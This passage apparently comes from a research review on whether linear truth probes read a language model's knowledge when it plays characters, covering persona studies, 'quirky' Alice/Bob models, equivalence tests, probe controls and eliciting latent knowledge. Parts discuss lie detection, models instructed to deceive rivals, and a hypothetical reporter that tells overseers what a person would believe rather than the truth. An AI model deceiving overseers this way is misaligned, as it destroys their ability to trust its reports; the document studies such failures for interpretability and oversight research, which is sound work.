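Researchers disagree about what to call this. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence about feelings in language models, takes the result as support for the persona selection model's prediction that belief-like states change with the character. Lampinen and colleagues avoid calling what changes a "belief" and prefer to say that the representations adjust to the model's current role.

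### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in nearly every choice that could matter:

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Probe training | Plain true and false statements | Yes-or-no questions, including opposite-day examples |
| Place of the statement | The user's message | The model's reply |
| Source of the character | A description, biographical facts or further training | A conversation that has already taken place |
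| Questions | Many beliefs of a past era | The topic of that conversation |

Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements into the model's own turn made no significant difference to their results. This is evidence against what seems the obvious explanation, that it matters where the statement appears. That explanation is plausible because the character says the "Yes" in the model's reply, so a probe there may pick up whether the answer suits the character, whereas a statement in the user's message doesn't commit the character to anything.

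A later study also counts against this explanation. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts for 15 characters who contradict established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*. Three models answered about 100 questions per character, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. The researchers then put both answers after the character's prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. All the answers appeared in the model's own turn, and the models had written the falsehoods themselves.

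Many earlier probes failed this test. One kind reads the activations after the model is asked whether it has just lied. Its AUROC on Llama fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers followed the same prompt. A probe trained on plain facts in chat format reached 0.89 on Llama but only 0.22 on Gemma 4 31B. Von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples with instructions to give the wrong answer, much as Lampinen and colleagues had done with opposite day. With these examples, the AUROC was 0.98 on Llama, 0.99 on Gemma 4 and 0.90 on Gemma 3 27B.

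The last of these is the model whose scores reversed in the chakra conversation, so one-line characters and long conversations seem to affect the same model differently, even when the probe's training includes instructions to answer wrongly and the answers appear in the model's own turn. The comparison isn't exact, because one probe reads the word "Yes" or "No" and the other reads the marker at the end of a full sentence. Still, it makes the conversation itself, or the choice of questions, a better explanation for the reversal than the placement of the answers. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and name long conversations as a next step.

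The choice of questions probably affects the results too. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly and consistently. Gemma got 22% of the chakra questions wrong before the conversation began, so its knowledge of that subject was less secure. In the later study, fictional characters always had the lowest scores, and the AUROC on Gemma 3 was only 0.69 for a wizard from *Harry Potter*. The researchers suggest that text about fictional worlds is so plentiful and consistent that models mix facts about those worlds with facts about the real one.

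Text that contradicts what a model has learned also changes how the model represents truth. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between two directions that separate true from false statements, one with an accompanying passage and one without, in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The angle was never zero, and it was larger for passages that contradicted the model's knowledge than for passages that agreed with it. A probe trained without such text is therefore likely to be less accurate where a character asserts falsehoods at length.

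All of these results would fit an account in which a model in character represents both whether a claim is true and whether the character accepts it, and a probe's score may mix the two. Sturgeon and colleagues found some evidence that the representations are separate. A probe trained to tell believed falsehoods from rejected ones was right 95% of the time, and its direction was unrelated to that of the truth probe. On this account, the character's acceptance of a claim would add only a little to the truth score after a short description of Darwin. It could affect the score more than the claim's truth does after a conversation in which the model has repeatedly asserted the same claims. Nobody has tested this account directly. If it is right, a probe trained on topic questions from many such conversations, labelled by the real facts, would still find the right answers after the chakra conversation.

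Neither study shows that the model uses the information the probe reads. Lampinen and colleagues measured activations after the answer had appeared, so those activations can't have caused it. Sturgeon and colleagues found only a correlation between probe scores and the defence of a claim.

### Characters who know less

The characters in these experiments all hold false beliefs, but none of them is simply less able. Darwin, for example, was wrong about some things and an expert on others. A pupil who hasn't learned fractions may instead have no opinion on whether ½ + ⅓ is ⅚ or ⅖. A probe that sorts statements into true and false has no separate category for what a character doesn't know.

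The closest evidence about imitating novices is the last row of the table of score changes, which covers modern facts that a historical character could not have known. Prompting lowered the scores of these facts by 1.73, only slightly more than the 1.61 for truths the character would have accepted, even though the prompts stated the limits of the character's knowledge, such as that Darwin knew nothing of DNA. If novices are like Darwin in this respect, a model imitating a novice would still represent the facts the novice doesn't know.

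That would still not show whether the model works out an answer that the novice couldn't. Recognising "½ + ⅓ = ⅚" as true is easier than adding the fractions without being given the answer. A model might recognise the correct sum in every role but work it out only when it plays someone who can add fractions. Truth probes have so far tested only whether models recognise true statements.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) studies something closer to plain ignorance, though it examines models' replies, not their activations. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish where a mirror is hidden, within earshot of a game character who doesn't speak the language. When the researchers changed the object and the hiding place, the character's reply changed to match, so the model was using words that the character couldn't understand. Adding a note that the character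 had not understood the speech stopped this. The Spanish sentence was in the prompt both times, so the note may have changed only how the model used the sentence, not whether it represented the meaning. Running a probe for the hiding place with and without the note could test this.

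## How to test whether knowledge stays fixed across conditions

A researcher can run a probe for the hiding place with and without the note. To learn what the model knows from the two readings, the researcher also has to check that the note changed the reply, that the probe really reads the hiding place, and that the readings are close enough to count as the same.

An invented case shows what this involves. A language model plays Mia, who is eleven. One prompt states that she has learned fractions and the other that she has not, and the rest of the wording is identical. When Mia hasn't learned fractions, does the model still encode the fact that ½ + ⅓ = ⅚? A full test has seven steps:

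1. Choose statements whose truth is certain and which the model judges correctly when it plays no role. Otherwise, a poor reading may only mean that the model never knew the answer.
2. Keep each question the same, word for word, and change only the condition. Any difference then comes from the condition.
3. Check that the written answers changed. If Mia adds fractions correctly under both prompts, the model hasn't imitated her ignorance.
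4. Read the same property from the activations under each condition, because the written answers can't show what the model still encodes.
5. Apply the probe trained under one condition to the other without retraining it. Two separately trained probes can both succeed even if the model encodes the fact differently in each condition.
6. Change the internal state and see whether the answer changes. A probe can find information that has no effect on the output.
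7. Repeat the test with random features, unrelated questions and a second wording of the same condition. These controls measure how much of an effect comes from disturbing the network or rewording the prompt.

### Choosing the questions and checking the answers

Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five of the ordinary assistant's answers to each question to check that it knew the facts. Their prompts could describe a character but not state the character's beliefs about those facts. If a prompt stated those beliefs, a probe might read a copy of them from the prompt.

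The condition should also come before the question. Most language models process text from left to right, so a description of Mia that follows "½ + ⅓" can't affect the activations at the sum. Those activations would be the same for both Mias because of the prompt's layout, whatever the model had learned about pupils.

A change in the overall error rate can mislead. In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, two of the models gave rivals false answers about half the time. When he separated the trials by the true value, he found that each model gave all rivals the same answer. Similarly, if Mia marked every sum "true", she would be right on half of a balanced test, so researchers should count her errors on true and false statements separately.

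### Carrying a probe from one condition to another

A probe's readings in a new format are meaningful only if the probe works in that format. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text, then tested it on ordinary true and false statements in chat format. It still separated true from false well at layer 56 of Llama (AUROC 0.92) but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Their readings from layer 30 are therefore weaker evidence than those from layer 56.

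Retraining the probe for each condition can create a difference that a single probe doesn't show. Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, using 14 different wordings. Probes retrained for each wording, using only honest exchanges with allies, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on exchanges with rivals. A single probe trained under a fifteenth wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986 on the same trials, although both had scored perfectly on exchanges with allies. Someone who saw only the retrained probes' scores might have concluded that some instructions reversed what the model represents as true.

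The direction of transfer also matters. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored close to chance on the dishonest character's statements, but when Ying and colleagues trained a probe on the character's statements and tested it on ordinary truths, it did clearly worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

A probe can fail to transfer even when the model still encodes the knowledge. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest answers. Of three probes, only the one trained on this benchmark detected the lies in its section on hazardous knowledge. For Mia, a researcher should therefore also train a probe under the prompt that says she hasn't learned fractions, using statements about fractions labelled by whether they are actually true. If this probe works and the transferred one doesn't, the model still encodes the facts, but in a different way. If both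 fail, the facts may be missing or may be in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Quirky models: Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, ran an early direct test of probe transfer. They trained eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob.

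In the addition task, the model judges a line such as "23 + 45 = 78". The true sum is 68, so Alice calls the line false. Bob accepts a result whose first digit is one too high, so he calls it true.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The informative questions are those on which the two characters disagree, because a probe that only predicts the model's output will also be right where they agree. In the middle layers, the probes usually still identified the correct answer when the model was answering as Bob. In later layers, they sometimes matched Bob's answer instead. Choosing the layer that worked best on Bob's prompts would therefore have biased the test toward finding that knowledge stays fixed. The researchers instead used only Alice's data to choose the layer, taking the earliest one whose probe achieved at least 95% of the best improvement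 over chance.

They measured success as the share of a gap that the transferred probe recovers:

Share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, measured against the true answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.53. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the true answers in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.89. The best method uses the activations with each of the two possible answers added to the prompt. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, for an AUROC of about 0.85. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap.

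The missing quarter is mostly due to the limits of the transferred probe. A probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on the true answers within Bob's prompts scored 0.862, and one trained on Alice's scored 0.867, so the correct answers were almost as easy to read when the model was playing Bob.

Before the experiment, the researchers had set out three possibilities based on simulator theory. A model might encode what a character knows only while playing that character. It might encode every character's answers all the time. Or it might always encode the truth, or some typical view, and adjust only its output to suit the character. The transfer from Alice to Bob counts against the first possibility. Probes trained on Bob's answers did not match the model's output when applied to Alice's prompts, which suggests that Bob's answers remain encoded too.

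This result may be easier to get on the addition task than on others. Bob's error is defined by the true sum, so a model may have to work out the right answer to give the wrong one. The name also comes after the sum, so the model processes the sum before it reads who is answering. Another of the 12 tasks has neither feature. The name comes first, followed by two sentences, and the model has to say whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Bob answers "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", so the model can give his answer without understanding how the sentences are related. The best method still recovered 98% of the gap on this task, compared with 92% for addition.

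Two other tasks show why researchers need to check first that the model behaves differently for each character. The models hardly learned Bob's errors about capital cities and about who wrote which books. For capitals, the floor in the harder test was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and dividing by such a small gap gave a recovered share of −103%. This figure is meaningless because the model was answering nearly the same way for both characters.

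The results also depend on how the model learns its two characters. Mallen and colleagues mostly trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best method in the harder test fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Bob also differs from a novice because he follows one odd rule. The training that taught the model this rule also taught it to answer correctly as Alice, whereas a model that plays Mia from a short description has had no such training.

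Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's answers without any examples of them, by looking for internal readings unlike Alice's. This worked well, with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tested many more kinds of detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The earlier average depended on which detectors, models and tasks were included.

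### Changing the internal state

To test whether a probe's direction affects the answer, Mallen and colleagues reflected the activations in it, as in a mirror:

h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w

Here h is the activation vector, μ is the average activation, and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The term in angle brackets is the signed distance of h from the average along w. A distance of +3 becomes −3, and everything at right angles to w stays the same.

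The direction that best separated true statements from false ones did not have the largest effect on the models' answers. Reflecting activations along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements changed the answers far more than reflecting them along the direction found by logistic regression, the usual way of training a probe. The effects were also fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best. A failed intervention may therefore mean that the researcher chose a poor direction or layer.

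An intervention can also work differently in each condition. Lampinen and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations along a fixed direction before it answered, and in some conversations the same push changed its answers in opposite ways at different points. So a researcher who strengthens the signal for ½ + ⅓ = ⅚ should test it under both prompts. If Mia then writes ⅚ under the prompt where she hasn't learned fractions, the information can affect her answer, though the model may not normally use it that way.

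### Controls

Random features provide a baseline for interventions. In Maia-2, amplifying them hardly improved the model's moves. Random directions provide a similar baseline for probes. Mallen and colleagues drew directions at random and used Alice's easy questions only to decide which end of each direction meant "true". Reasonably good random probes were fairly common. In Bob's prompts, some matched the truth and others matched Bob's answers. A single probe that transfers successfully is therefore weak evidence unless it clearly does better than most random ones.

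Unrelated questions test whether an effect is specific. Changing Mia's knowledge of fractions should not change her answer to 12 + 7 or how the model's activations represent that sum. If an intervention on fractions also improves her whole-number addition, it has made the model more accurate in general or pushed it out of the role.

Rewording a condition shows how much the readings vary for reasons unrelated to knowledge. "Mia has not learned fractions" and "Mia missed every lesson on fractions" describe nearly the same pupil. If the readings differ as much between these two prompts as between the original pair, the original difference is weak evidence of a change in knowledge about fractions. Wording can have a large effect. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on one kind of arithmetic problem transferred poorly to factual statements. When the prompt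 asked the model to judge whether the statements were true, the same kind of probe reached an average AUROC of 0.96. The study also used control prompts to check that extra words alone did not explain the improvement.

Researchers also have to rule out other properties that correlate with truth. Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests to do this. The first is the bracket test, in which the wrong answer follows the instructions. In the second, a scoring rule and worked examples make a false answer more likely. In the third, the prompt states that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so, which separates a character's belief from an instruction to express it. Every probe they evaluated from earlier work failed at least one test.

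### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the probe classifies fraction statements correctly 96.0% of the time when Mia has learned fractions and 95.6% when she hasn't (all figures for Mia are invented). The difference is −0.4 percentage points. If its standard error (the uncertainty due to sampling) is 1 point, the usual test finds no significant difference. But the data are compatible with a loss of 2 points, so the test hasn't shown that the knowledge stayed fixed. A small or noisy study will nearly always find no significant difference, whatever the model encodes.

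Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim was based on a non-significant result.

In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then assumes that the true difference is at least that large and checks whether the data rule this out, once for a loss and once for a gain. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that at the usual 5% level this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

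With a standard error of 0.2 points, the 90% interval for Mia is −0.4 ± 1.645 × 0.2, or −0.73 to −0.07. This is inside a margin of 1 point in either direction, so the two readings are equivalent by that standard. The interval excludes zero, and so does the wider 95% interval used to test for a difference, which runs from −0.79 to −0.01. The reading therefore changes with the condition, but by less than a point. The table adds three other invented results:

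| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Differs from zero | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.73 to −0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.43 to 0.23 | No | Yes |
| −3.0 | 0.5 | −3.82 to −2.18 | Yes | No |
| −0.4 | 1.0 | −2.04 to 1.24 | No | No |

Only the first two rows support invariance. The last row is inconclusive, but it is the row most easily mistaken for invariance if reported as "no significant difference."

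Using the same questions under both conditions makes a precise answer much cheaper. For paired measurements, Lakens gives the standard error as:

√(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂) / √N

SD₁ and SD₂ measure how much the scores vary from question to question under each condition, r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and N is the number of questions. A probe that is right 96% of the time has an SD of about 19.6 points. If the probe mostly fails on the same questions under both prompts, so that r is 0.8, about 3,800 questions give a standard error of 0.2 points. If each prompt gets different questions, the researcher would need about 19,200 per prompt for the same standard error.

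The researcher should fix the margin before seeing the data and give a reason for it. One approach is to estimate how large a loss of knowledge would explain the change in behaviour, then set the margin below that. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that weakens muscles. If earlier work shows that a fall of 0.3 in pH would cause as much weakness as the drug does, a margin of 0.1 is strict enough to reject acidity as a sufficient explanation.

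The same reasoning works for Mia. Suppose her correct answers fall from 94% to 12%. If lost knowledge explained the whole drop, the model would have lost the fact for about 82% of the questions. A probe is right 96% of the time where the fact is encoded and 50% of the time, by guessing, where it isn't, so its accuracy should fall by about 0.82 × 46, or 38 points. If it falls by less than 1 point, the model has completely lost the fact for at most about 2% of the questions.

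A claim of invariance also has to specify which conditions it covers. Jiao and colleagues used a 1-point margin for Maia-2. Their probes' average loss was within that margin when transferred between ratings, but the loss was about 3 points from the highest rating to the lowest.

### Four possible results

Once the researcher has compared both the internal readings and the behaviour, there are four possible results:

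| | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reading stays the same | The model keeps the knowledge and uses it in the same way, or it ignores the condition | The model keeps the knowledge but uses it differently |
| Internal reading changes | The model encodes the knowledge in another form, or the answer is too coarse to show the change | The model has lost the knowledge or encodes it differently, or the probe is following the role |

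Mia's lesson could produce all four. The researcher tests a rule (the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum), a fact (½ + ⅓ = ⅚), a judgement (how likely Mia is to solve a fraction problem) and one of Mia's beliefs (that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖). The rule and the fact each have a probe that sorts true statements from false ones. A third probe reads the model's estimate of Mia's chances, and a fourth reads whether the model represents her as accepting the wrong sum.

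| Item | Internal reading: learned / not learned | Behaviour: learned / not learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 97% / 97% accuracy | Mia applies the rule in 98% / 98% of answers |
| Fact | 96.0% / 95.6% accuracy | Mia gives the right sum in 94% / 12% |
| Judgement | 90% / 15% estimated chance of success | Mia says ½ + ⅓ is harder than 12 + 7 in 99% / 99% |
| Belief | Present in 5% / 80% of cases | Mia writes ⅖ in 4% / 71% |

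The result for the rule stays the same, as it should. This item alone could not rule out that the model had ignored the description of Mia, as most models in the exam study ignored the label "weak student". But Mia's fraction answers do change, so the model did not ignore the description.

The arithmetic fact is the case that resembles Maia-2. Mia stops giving the right sum, but the model still encodes it. An intervention is most useful here because it can show whether the model can use the retained information to answer correctly.

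Mia's estimated chance of success falls internally from 90% to 15%, but asking whether she finds fractions or whole numbers harder can't reveal the change, because she finds fractions harder in both conditions. Asking for the percentage would probably reveal it. The estimate should change, because it's about Mia. If the probe for the fact had become less accurate while her answers stayed correct, the more likely explanation would be that the model had encoded the fact in a form the probe couldn't read.

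Mia's belief changes in both columns, as it should in a faithful imitation. This change also shows that the method can detect changes in the activations, which makes the steady reading for the fact more convincing. If the probe for the fact showed the same pattern, the result would be harder to interpret, as it was for Gemma's answers about chakras.

### The statistical ancestor

Before these experiments, *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) used relations that stay the same across conditions to find the causes of a measured quantity, called the target. The way the target depends on all of its direct causes should be the same in every environment, meaning every set of circumstances in which someone collected data. A relation between things that merely happen to go together can change from one environment to the next.

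Invariant causal prediction tests every set of possible causes for a target variable. It rejects a set if the target's relation to that set differs between environments, then reports only the variables found in every remaining set.

Suppose the target is the next position in a chess game, and the environments are games by players rated 1000 and 2000. The next position depends on the rating if we know only the current position, but not if we also know the move, so the method would report the position and the move as causes. In the card game, a bet is stronger evidence of a good card when a strong player makes it, so the method would reject the bet as an explanation of the card. Since the card is good half the time at either skill level, the method would report no causes for it.

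The method also identifies no causes from a single environment, because there is no second environment in which a relation could differ. With several environments, a researcher who sets the error rate at 5% has at least a 95% chance of reporting no false causes.

This guarantee requires that the environments not act directly on the target or on a hidden factor that influences it, though they may differ in any way that affects the possible causes. If a chess server let players rated below 1200 take back their blunders, the rating would directly affect the next position, and the current position and the move would no longer be enough to predict it.

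The method keeps a set when the test result is non-significant. This does no harm because keeping an extra set can only shorten the final list of causes, so weak data lead to fewer reported causes. In a test of a model's knowledge, the same rule would make a researcher with weak data more likely to conclude that the knowledge stayed fixed. Equivalence tests are meant to prevent that error.

Peters and colleagues assume that the environment does not change the target's own mechanism, and they use this assumption to discover causes. With a language model, the researcher has to test the assumption, because the description of Mia enters the same network that computes the sum and can directly affect the activations that the probe reads.

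## What an invariance cannot show

Suppose the test on Mia succeeds, and the probe classifies ½ + ⅓ = ⅚ as true whether or not she is described as having learned fractions. This shows that something in the network doesn't depend on the description of Mia. It doesn't show that the model knows the sum, because things other than facts about the world also stay the same when the description changes.

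### Errors that every imitated agent shares

Every player in a model's training games, from beginner to master, might wrongly treat a certain endgame as a win when perfect defence would draw. A network trained on those games would probably represent the position as winning at every rating, and that representation would be as stable as a correct one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a similar problem, in which one language model checks another. Two models judge the same claims, and a false agreement occurs when both accept a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which they accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

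False agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of two models accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, this rises to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.28 for probes across different models. One model under two prompts uses the same weights, so its errors are likely to be more strongly correlated. Better models don't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

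Checking for contradictions reveals some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts only the false claim is consistent, so the check cannot distinguish it from a model that is right. In their worked example, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of these pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the check detects the error. In the other four, the shared error looks like agreement on the truth. In their experiments with probes, the check caught between 5% and 77% of shared errors. It would miss a misconception that every imitated pupil applies consistently.

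The best reply is to take the truth from a source that doesn't depend on the imitated agents. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) does this with tablebases, which give the exact result under perfect play for chess positions with few pieces. Even the best players make errors in these positions, so a researcher can select ones that players of every rating tend to misjudge. If a network's reading matches the tablebase there at every rating, shared human error can't explain the match. The objection is also weak against the probes for threats and forks in Maia-2, because a program computed their labels from the board.

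### What a probe or a new output layer may add

A probe's reading can also stay the same across ratings because the probe computes the property itself. Suppose a network keeps a copy of the board in its last layer at every rating. A powerful enough probe could then find an attack on the queen at every rating, even if the network never detected it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

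They propose a check called a control task. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

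| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network.

Selectivity can also differ when accuracy hardly does. In the language model that Hewitt and Liang studied, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggest this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. In a chess network, a probe might likewise be equally accurate at two ratings but read a threat directly at one and work it out from the positions of the pieces at the other. Researchers should therefore run the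 control task under every condition.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the control task unnatural, and that its best solution is pure memorisation. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on the control task comes only from the probe. The paper's own method scored 74% on random labels, which would make it look unselective, but its other tests suggested otherwise.

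Researchers can instead design the control around a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning help a model reach the right answer when inserted. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only where a state came from. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same point in the chain. All 50 probes in the main results outperformed their shuffled controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average in the two models.

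A probe that predicts from Maia-2's activations whether a square is threatened could take an obvious shortcut and rely on the kind of piece that stands there. A matching control would shuffle the "threatened" labels among positions with the same piece on that square. The real probes should do better than probes trained on the shuffled labels. A bishop attacks a distant queen only if every square between them is empty, and a linear probe can't generally check this from the pieces alone, so the network itself must have computed most of this.

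The same doubt applies to the output layers that Jiao and colleagues retrained to recover strong moves from Maia-2's low-rating states. The new layers might have learned some chess instead of revealing what the network already represented. The choice of training targets limits this possibility, because every target was a move that Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting. Layers trained only on the highest-rating states also worked well on the low-rating ones.

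When Maia-2 is conditioned on a low rating, its internal state may contain the information needed to work out the best move without encoding the move itself. For example, the state could encode that a bishop attacks the queen and, separately, which squares are safe, and the new layer could learn to combine them. To measure how much the layer contributes, researchers could retrain it on a copy of Maia-2 with random weights and count how often it finds the best move in new positions.

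### A character's opinion in place of the answer

Several things can stay the same at once, and a method that looks for one may find another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed this for contrast-consistent search, a way of looking for knowledge in a model's activations without labelled examples. The method gives the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". It then trains a probe to produce two probabilities, p₊ and p₋, that make this quantity as small as possible:

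(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The hope was that few features other than knowledge would satisfy both requirements.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can perfectly satisfy the consistency and confidence conditions of contrast-consistent search by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question. Suppose a probe detects whether the question contains the word "banana". When the word is there, it assigns probability p₊ = 1 to the answer "yes" and p₋ = 0 to the answer "no", and it does the reverse when the word isn't there. The loss, (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)², is (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0 in the first case and (0 − 0)² + 0² = 0 in the second, so the probe gets a perfect score even though it detects only whether the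 word is present.

The theorem shows that such probes exist, not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, a language model had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added a sentence to each review saying whether a character called Alice thought it was positive or negative, and chose her opinion at random. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment.

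In another experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The model had to name the topic of a text after seeing examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, when she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly found the right topic.

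Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe on the film reviews may have tracked only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, rather than her belief.

They expect later methods to face the same difficulty. A capable model represents the beliefs of many people, and those beliefs follow much the same consistency rules as knowledge. Invariance is another such rule. For instance, a typical teacher's belief about ½ + ⅓ doesn't change when the prompt makes Mia a weaker pupil.

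Invariance rules out explanations that depend on anything the researcher deliberately varies. A probe that follows Alice's opinion would fail a test that reverses her opinion and leaves the review alone. Similarly, the researcher can separate the sum itself from the teacher's belief about it only by using prompts in which the teacher is wrong. However, researchers can only design such tests for rival explanations they have thought of.

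Labels for the right answers also help, and an ordinary supervised probe worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to do without labels, using a method that removes distractions such as stray words by adjusting the activations in groups. The method didn't help when the prompt changed how the model represented the knowledge itself, and the paper acknowledges that the method doesn't separate general knowledge from simulated knowledge.

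### What the model knows and what a person would believe

Labels supplied by people can also be wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera, the predicted video still shows a diamond. The system must have taken the tampering into account to predict that video correctly, but a person who watched it would label the diamond as safe.

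The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator converts the system's own information about the vault into an answer.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

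They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contain no such cases. If the people who label the data make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces them.

A human simulator could easily pass a test of invariance. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on grandmasters' judgments of who is winning in chess positions. The probe may read the true value of a position or what a grandmaster would think of it, and neither depends on whether the model is imitating a player rated 1100 or 2000. Testing the probe on tablebase positions that grandmasters misjudge would show which of the two it reads.

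No tablebase exists for the vault, so the developers have to hope that a reporter trained on easy cases stays honest on hard ones. The quirky models give some grounds for hope, since probes trained on Alice's easy questions recovered most of the truth on Bob's hard ones. Christiano and colleagues deliberately set a strict standard, rejecting any training method for which they can describe one plausible situation, however unlikely, where it fails. Their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

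### Goals and mistakes in the same behaviour

An observer who has only an agent's behaviour faces a stricter limit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a planner p, which turns the goal into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. If π is the observed behaviour, a correct account of the agent has to satisfy:

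p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour π and any goal, some planner produces π from that goal. The one-line proof uses the planner that produces π whatever the goal is.

As a small example, suppose a player leaves her queen where a distant bishop can take it. In another position, she moves her rook away from an attacking knight. Each of these accounts fits both moves:

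| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| To win | Chooses well but overlooks distant bishops |
| To lose the queen and keep the rook | Chooses perfectly |
| To lose | Reverses the goal, then plans like the player in the first row |
| None | Follows fixed habits whatever the goal |

We can extend every row to cover all the moves she would ever make, so watching more games won't separate them.

Preferring the simplest account doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in any reasonable programming language, accounts like the second and fourth are among the shortest, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. The third is about as short as the first, since it only reverses the goal twice. They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person is longer than the empty ones because it has to specify many biases. An observer therefore needs assumptions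 that the behaviour can't supply, about what people want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

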